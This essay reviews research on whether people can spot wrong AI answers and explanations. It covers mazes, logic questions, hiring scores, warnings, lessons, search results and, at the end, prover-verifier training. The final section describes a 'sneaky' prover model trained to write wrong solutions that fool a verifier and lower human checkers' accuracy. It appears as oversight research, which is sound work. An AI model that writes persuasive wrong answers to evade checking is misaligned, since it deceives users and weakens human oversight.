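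The later results do not show that wrong explanations harmed people's ability to classify buildings on their own. Participants who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as those who had seen only the AI's answers, and better than those who had worked without AI. They did worse than participants who had seen correct explanations, but the difference was not significant at the conventional level (p = 0.085). In *Don't be Fooled*, an earlier version of the paper, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) treated the same p-value as support for their hypothesis. In the published version, they write that the data do not support it, although the abstract still mentions impaired performance.

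There is better evidence that wrong explanations made people worse at describing the styles. When participants described each style in their own words, those who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). The wrong-explanation group did not score significantly lower than the other two groups. A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed well with those of two people.

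People may learn to recognise a style from labelled photographs even if they ignore or misunderstand the explanations. Learning this way would be much harder with the screening reply, which contains one case and a rule. If the rule is wrong, the patient has no set of correct examples from which to learn a better one.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from five studies with 731 people by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path from the start to that exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

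Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, often without realising it. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives people no new reason to check. If it takes much less, more people will check and fewer will accept wrong answers.

A sum with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a right answer earns a person V cents and the AI is wrong with probability p. Solving the maze takes effort worth s cents to her, and checking the explanation takes effort worth c. Assume that checking always reveals an error, after which she solves the maze herself. Her three options are worth, on average:

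- accepting the answer: (1 − p) × V
- solving the maze alone: V − s
- checking the explanation: V − c − p × s

Suppose V is 50 cents and p is 20%. A hard maze takes 20 cents of effort to solve and an easy one takes 2. Checking a highlighted path takes 5 cents of effort in a hard maze and 2 in an easy one. Checking written directions in a hard maze takes 15.

| | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
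| Hard maze, no explanation | **40** | 30 | not possible |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 | 30 | **41** |
| Hard maze, written directions | **40** | 30 | 31 |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 40 | **48** | 47.6 |

The highlighted path changes the best choice only in the hard maze, and the results followed the same pattern. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in the hard mazes, while explanations made no difference to over-reliance in the easy mazes because people could find the exit themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in mazes of medium difficulty, but did not find one.

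They then replaced the highlighted path with the same path written in words, such as "left, up, right, up". People accepted more wrong answers with the written directions than with the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes. The written directions were no better than no explanation.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing two versions of one explanation, and the version that was easier to use helped people catch more errors. But anyone could understand "left, up, right, up" and put it in other words. It is harder to follow dozens of such steps through the maze to see whether one of them hits a wall. Readers can therefore understand an explanation fully and still have to do a lot of work to check it.

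In an exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the errors even more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people took part, each seeing about three wrong answers, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI system blindly when they can see that it is wrong. The result is less encouraging for real explanations, because a system that could detect that its path had crossed a wall could have avoided crossing it.

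People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze paid 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the last study, participants chose between more pay without an explanation and less pay with one. They were willing to give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They valued explanations more in medium mazes than in easy ones, even though explanations had not reduced over-reliance in either.

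By the same reasoning, people have less to gain from checking an AI that is rarely wrong. Checking is better than accepting only when p × (V − s) is greater than c. In the hard maze with the highlighted path, p × (V − s) is 6 cents and c is 5 cents. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time instead of 20%, p × (V − s) would fall to 0.3 cents, and a person who behaved as the theory assumes would stop checking. AI systems in these experiments were usually wrong 20% to 50% of the time, so the results may overstate how often people would check a more reliable one.

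### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Explanations in words worked poorly for mazes but much better for logic questions. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 provided the AI's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
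|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

When students saw the AI's explanations, they accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Since both rates rose, the explanations cannot just have made students more trusting or more suspicious.

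Students also rated the AI's explanations clearer on average than the experts' (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5). So they corrected wrong answers most often with the explanations they found clearest, the opposite of what we would expect if clarity led people to accept errors. They still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

The result needs repeating because each group had only 20 students, so the rise in recovery amounts to 16 more corrections out of 80 wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for the differences in recovery and in accuracy, which suggests that one of them is a copying error. The difference in accuracy is large enough to be convincing, but the improvement in recovery is less certain.

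It is also uncertain whether the explanations helped because they were clear. A language model may have to misread the passage or skip a step to justify a wrong answer to a logic question, and a student could notice this and become suspicious. In that case, the explanations helped because they were visibly flawed when the answer was wrong, and a more convincing explanation of the same wrong answer would have fooled more people.

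Cohen and colleagues got different results with visual puzzles, in which a person works out which shape completes a pattern. They gave ten puzzles to 100 students, and again six of the AI's answers were right. Students who saw an AI-written explanation agreed with 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities for each option agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. The difference in recovery between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and different AI models had produced the answers.

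A smaller study followed 27 students through each step of the same kind of puzzle. Their accuracy was 37.0% on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. The explanation raised only their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. On puzzles where students had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, they were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

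The contrast may arise because readers can easily compare a written explanation with a written question. For a visual puzzle, they have to turn sentences about shapes and positions back into a picture, as participants in the maze studies had to turn "left, up, right" back into a path. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason too, but note that the tasks also differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations.

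### Does the cost of checking explain the results?

The results from the mazes and visual puzzles suggest a way to reconcile the studies. An explanation may help when it shows readers something they can easily check, and may mislead when it only gives them reasons to believe the answer.

Several results are consistent with this. The people who judged engineering exam questions could not easily check the model's reasoning, and explanations mainly made them accept more right answers. The medical students knew too little to check anything and were fooled by misleading explanations. In research by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues also cite, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but cited sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers can look up a source, and they can see that two statements conflict without any outside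 knowledge.

The results on logic questions support the theory that explanations help when checking is easy less strongly than they seem to. Explanations may have helped there because a student could easily compare them with the passage. But in an earlier experiment by Bansal and others, explanations did not reduce over-reliance on LSAT questions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that those explanations were too complicated to check easily. Both interpretations could be right, since the expert explanations that helped less in Cohen and colleagues' study came from that experiment. But using the difficulty of checking to explain both results requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on those results.

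The results of an experiment on job applications are the hardest to explain. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had 218 people rate six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. For each applicant, participants saw a CV and an AI system's suitability score. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

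Hunsicker and colleagues designed the charts for the inaccurate scores to contain errors that participants could find by checking the applicant's CV. In one chart, the applicant's grade counted strongly against her, as did her English skills to some degree, but the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

Participants did notice that something was wrong with the inaccurate scores. Their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not, although the effect was small (a correlation of −0.17 between seeing the charts and distance from the inaccurate scores). The charts made no significant difference for the accurate scores. Participants who saw the charts also felt that they understood the system better,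 with an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for those who did not.

Someone who thinks people check AI answers only when it is worth the effort could reply that these participants, some of whom were psychology students earning course credit, had little reason to be accurate. Even an easy check is not worthwhile if nothing depends on it. That could explain why the charts failed to help, but not why they did harm. If people had ignored the charts, their ratings should have matched those of people who never saw them.

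The harm makes more sense if explanations give people a reason to accept the answer but only sometimes give them a way to test it. A person who reads that an applicant lost points for her grade and her English may take these as two more facts against her. If the reader doesn't compare them with the CV, the explanation has only made the low score look better supported.

It may also matter whether a check can show for certain that the answer is wrong. A path that goes through a wall is definitely wrong. A bar chart that counts a good grade against an applicant is strange, but a participant might suppose that other applicants had better grades, or that the system had information about the job that she lacked. That may also be why people who saw Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment formula stayed closer to its mistakes, since they couldn't be sure its price per bathroom was wrong without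 knowing the local market.

This revised account covers more of the evidence, but I-have-seen-the-answers reasoning is easy, so it needs a test on new material.

Researchers could first measure how long a separate group of people takes to check each explanation and how sure they are of their verdicts. The researchers could then use both measurements to predict which explanations will help, before anyone sees the results.

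The screening reply would be a good test case. In one version, the AI could conclude that a positive result means a 99% chance of illness because the test detects 99% of people who are ill. In another, it could reach the same false conclusion after stating that 99 of every 5,094 people who test positive are ill. Readers could easily restate either version, but only the second includes numbers that plainly contradict the 99%, and comparing them takes no medical knowledge.

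If the revised account is right, more readers should reject the 99% in the version with the counts, without also rejecting more of the correct explanations written in the same style. If they accept the 99% just as often, then readers need a reason to start checking as well as an easy and conclusive way to check.

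## What helps readers who understand an explanation to check it?

Readers are better at telling wrong AI answers from correct ones when they can compare the answers with an independent source, such as search results. Warnings and lessons about AI errors have weaker and less consistent effects, and some make people reject more correct answers without catching more wrong ones.

Counting only the errors people catch can make the wrong intervention look best. Carla, from the earlier table, catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of correct explanations. If 10 of every 100 explanations she reads are wrong, she catches 5 errors and rejects 4 or 5 correct explanations. A warning might make her more willing to object, until she favors neither accepting nor rejecting, without making her better at telling wrong explanations from correct ones. She would then catch 79% of errors and reject 21% of correct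 explanations, which is about 8 errors and 18 or 19 correct explanations. If she instead got a reference book that helped her catch 75% of errors while still rejecting 5% of correct explanations, she would catch slightly fewer errors than with the warning but reject only 4 or 5 correct explanations.

### Warnings that AI can be wrong

Chatbots often display a notice that they can make mistakes. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested such a notice on 419 people in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answer general knowledge questions correctly and then write two false versions of each answer. For a question about the Sun's colour seen from space, the correct answer was white, the slightly false one pale violet, and the very false one neon green.

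Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Average accuracy rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Very false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |

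The warning lowered people's ratings of false answers but not of correct ones, so it did more than make them more suspicious of every answer. The effect was small, and people who saw the warning still rated the slightly false answers above the midpoint of the scale. Two-thirds of the answers were false, which gave participants plenty of reason to heed the warning. People who see the same warning above hundreds of correct answers may stop reading it.

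Urging people to be sceptical has not helped. TRR 318, a German research centre that studies explanations of AI, describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI system that got worse as the experiment went on. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Marsh and Fazio found that a general warning also did not stop students from picking up false facts from stories.

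A general warning doesn't identify which answer is wrong, so it can make a reader more discerning only by prompting her to use knowledge she already has. Most people know enough about the Sun to doubt that it is neon green, but a warning would do little for a patient who doesn't know how to interpret her test result.

Warnings can also change what learners do without making them check more. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo, who practised linear equations with a program in which a fox called Maddox gave hints. Some pupils, chosen at random, saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them only to read it carefully.

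Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for those who did not (p = 0.02). They did not make significantly fewer mistakes or spend significantly longer on each step. Maddox's hints were always correct, so the experiment measured how often pupils sought help, not how well they detected errors. Pupils who saw the warning may have asked for more hints to compare one with the next, or because it made them less sure of their own work. If Maddox had been wrong, asking for more hints could have exposed them to more errors.

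### Lessons about AI errors

A lesson can explain why AI systems make mistakes and let people practise looking for them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short text on the subject did not help final-year high-school students. The students solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly.

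Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, students who had read the text also ignored correct advice more often. Reading it was therefore worse than having no lesson.

A longer, more practical lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. They then practised predicting whether a model would answer a question satisfactorily, asking it the question and judging the reply.

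Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 who had attended and 40 who had not, used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete replies.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a poor suggested question | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Rejected a good suggested question | 25.6% | 20.8% |
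| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who attended the workshop rejected more of the poor questions, but they were not significantly better at telling poor questions from good ones (an average d' of 0.53, compared with 0.28, p = 0.15). There is better evidence that they judged the chatbot's replies more accurately. When pupils used the suggested question and then said whether the reply was correct, the workshop group's verdicts depended more on whether the question was good (p = 0.012). More suspicion of every reply would not have produced this pattern.

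The workshop's benefits are still uncertain. Clerc and colleagues used the timetable to assign whole classes rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The poor replies were mostly incomplete rather than false. A pupil who notices that a reply doesn't answer her question might not notice that a complete, fluent reply is wrong.

What people learn about one kind of error may not carry over to another task. Li, Liu and colleagues gave 19 high-school students a two-and-a-half-hour lesson that covered out-of-date facts and invented references. Before and after the lesson, the students answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had brought her latest tour to Chicago, and looked for sources to support one side of a debate. After the lesson, they took many more precautions with the current events questions, but hardly any more when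 looking for sources. The researchers recorded precautions, such as checking another source, but not how many errors the students caught.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A reader who works out her own answer first can compare it with the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied "cognitive forcing functions", ways of making people think before they accept a recommendation. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes three of them: one made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another slowed them down, and another let them choose whether and when to see it.

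These measures reduced over-reliance more than showing people explanations did, and they helped people who enjoy demanding thought the most. People gave the lowest ratings to the measures that worked best, so a company might hesitate to adopt them. Part of the reduction in over-reliance could come from people becoming more willing to reject any recommendation, right or wrong.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people who answered before seeing the AI's answer with people who saw the AI's answer first. In one task, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and judged whether the mark on the skin was melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. In a harder task, 153 primary care doctors named the skin condition in each of 12 cases, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

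In half of the experimental conditions, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. In the other half, they saw the AI's answer before deciding, then decided again with it hidden. The order did not significantly affect the accuracy of their final decisions. The difference was half a percentage point among lay people and two points among doctors, though the estimate for doctors was uncertain enough that the true difference could be as large as nine points.

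Two groups can be equally accurate overall but catch different numbers of errors. Lay people saw five correct answers for every wrong one. If answering first raised the share of wrong answers they caught by 10 percentage points and the share of correct answers they rejected by 2, their overall accuracy would stay the same.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The largest increase among doctors, 19 points, was in the group that also saw explanations written by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department about the version published in August 2026, describes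 greater deference among both lay people and doctors as a clear finding, but the 2025 figures are less clear. The AI gave lay people only two wrong answers to catch, and a person who got both of those photographs wrong counted as deferential even if she would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

Lay people who answered a question before seeing the AI's answer still changed some right answers to wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points after they saw its answer alone, and by 21.1 points if a language model's explanation came with it. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points without an explanation and 13.4 points with one. So the explanations made them more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

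The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. But before the doctors saw the AI's answer, their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. The 320 medical students who did the same task were more likely than the doctors to defer to the AI, which is better evidence that expertise matters.

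Answering a question yourself first helps you check an AI's answer only if your own is likely to be right. The schoolchildren who judged the robot Pepper's replies had all answered first, and those who had got the problem wrong rejected nearly half of its correct replies. In the screening example, a patient who guessed before reading the reply would probably choose a high number, and the AI's 99% would then seem to confirm the guess.

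### Explaining the text back

Teachers often ask students to explain a text in their own words, which is a good way to find out whether they have followed it. But a patient who accurately restates the screening reply repeats the false 99%. Restating a text is also practice in recalling it, which usually strengthens memory. Bottoms and colleagues found that people who missed an error were more likely to give it as an answer later, and restating the error might make this more likely still.

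Explaining why each step follows is a different task. To justify the "therefore" in the screening reply, the patient would have to show how the three figures lead to 99%. She might discover that they don't, or that she doesn't know how to combine them, and either would give her a reason to check. But she could also just write that the test is 99% accurate and feel that she had explained it.

A more demanding exercise is to have students correct an AI system's known mistakes, and research on wrong worked examples offers some support for it. Nagashima and colleagues cite work by Booth and others in which students understood algebra more deeply after engaging with and correcting wrong solutions than after studying only correct ones. But correcting a solution already known to be wrong is easier than noticing that it is wrong, so the finding does not show whether the exercise would help students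 find new mistakes.

In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, trying to explain one thing also made people less confident that they understood other things. If explaining a text similarly makes people less confident in the text, they will reject more correct explanations as well as more wrong ones.

To separate these effects, researchers could give people a mix of correct and wrong explanations and ask some to restate them, others to justify each step, and others to read them twice. Comparing how often each group caught wrong explanations and how often it rejected correct ones would show whether restating or justifying helped people tell them apart. A quiz a week later, on the facts rather than the text, would show whether people who missed an error were more likely to remember it if they had written it down.

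### Search results and second opinions

Search results can supply knowledge that a reader lacks. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested search results with 560 people, using correct, slightly false and very false answers much like those in the warning experiment. One question was what happens to a person who swallows gum. The correct answer was that it usually passes through the body undigested. The slightly false answer added that gum can often block the intestines, and the very false answer was that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

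One group saw only the answers, another saw the top three Google results next to each answer, and a third had to run their own search and upload a screenshot of it. All three groups used the same five-point scale as in the warning experiment.

| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
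| Very false answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

People without search results rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than slightly false ones. The gap was 0.62 points for people who were given results and 0.74 for people who searched for themselves. Those who searched also rated correct answers higher than the other groups did. Search results therefore made people better at telling correct answers from slightly false ones, not just more suspicious. The warning widened the gap by only 0.18 points, but it was tested in a separate experiment with different answers and participants.

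Even with search results, people rated slightly false answers above the midpoint of the scale. About 91% of the results included a correct answer, so most people had the information they needed. They may not have compared the results closely with the model's answer, especially when most of that answer was true. A search result that agrees with most of an answer can seem to confirm all of it, which resembles the partial matching behind the Moses illusion.

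Participants who searched for themselves were more confident in their ratings of correct answers than the other two groups. For slightly false answers, confidence did not differ significantly between any two groups. Both groups with search results thought less of the model afterwards, which gives a company another reason to hesitate to provide them.

Search results help most with external errors that a reader can look up. If the screening reply gave the wrong figure for how common the disease is, the patient could probably find the right one by searching for the disease. The faulty step from three correct figures to 99% is harder to search for, because the patient would first have to suspect it.

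Outside the laboratory, people also have to decide to search. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave participants fact-checking tools while they used a chatbot to find information, but participants still relied on wrong answers. Some always checked and others never did, and the decision depended on their personal characteristics. A warmer chatbot also led people to agree with more wrong answers. The learners who used the statistics chatbot missed most of its errors, even though they had a textbook and search engines.

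Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. Careful people may be more likely to ask for a second opinion, so this doesn't prove that the second opinion helped. A second opinion is also less likely to help if both systems make the same mistakes.

A reader who doubts one AI system's answer whenever a second system disagrees will catch fewer errors if the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each system gets 10 of the same 100 questions wrong. If they share only one error, she doubts 9 of the first system's 10 wrong answers and 9 of its 90 correct ones. If they share five, she doubts 5 of the wrong answers and 5 of the correct ones, and her sensitivity (d′) falls from about 2.6 to 1.6. Asking the same system again could help even less, because it may repeat its mistake.

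### Shorter replies and expressions of doubt

Changing the text itself helps even readers who would never look for another source. After their first study of the statistics chatbot, Li, Song and colleagues shortened a chatbot's replies. Learners got better at detecting errors in logic, but they did not use other resources more. A shorter reply leaves readers with fewer statements to keep in mind when checking whether one follows from another. It gives them no new facts, so it is not surprising that the benefit concerned logical errors.

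Shortening a reply can also remove what a reader needs to check it. If the AI answered the patient's question with only "A positive result means a 99% chance of illness", she could no longer see that the conclusion does not follow from the other figures. Adding the number of healthy people who test positive would lengthen the reply but make its mistake easier to see. Brevity is useful when it cuts repetition and background but keeps the evidence for the conclusion.

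Li and colleagues also tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong replies, but the effect on their learning was mixed. They appear to have used the chatbot less. The researchers conclude that designers need to make the expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners working on the material when they turn away from the chatbot.

Like a general warning, a chatbot that sounds unsure about everything doesn't help a learner tell right replies from wrong ones. Wording that matches the model's internal probability of being right is more useful, and it helped participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, but it still fails when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

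Other changes to how a text is presented have had disappointing results. Flores Cruz found that presenting words slowly made readers object more often but no more accurately. Eslick and colleagues found that highlighting claims in red made readers more likely to repeat the false ones. Palod and colleagues added arguments against an answer, which looks more promising because such arguments can point to a specific weakness, but their groups of participants were small.

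### Training AI systems to write text that people can check

AI developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers tried this with a contest between models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the provers had to adapt.

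The researchers then gave people limited time to judge the solutions. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training the provers to satisfy a small verifier model had therefore changed how easily people could check the solutions, even though the provers weren't trained to satisfy human readers.

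The two results also show that what developers reward matters. The helpful prover earned reward only for correct solutions that were acceptable to the verifier. Rewarding acceptance alone would encourage a model to be convincing whether or not it was right, which is closer to what the sneaky prover learned. Rewarding correctness requires problems with known answers, and many questions people ask AI systems have no answer that a developer could use.

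People reading the helpful prover's solutions mainly need to catch its accidental mistakes. Their overall accuracy could rise because they accept more of its correct solutions, reject more of its wrong ones, or both. If training teaches the model to set out each step, accidental mistakes may be easier to spot. But training could also make solutions read so smoothly that people stop checking them. Researchers could test this by asking people to judge solutions the helpful prover got wrong by accident, from before and after training, mixed with equal numbers of its correct solutions.
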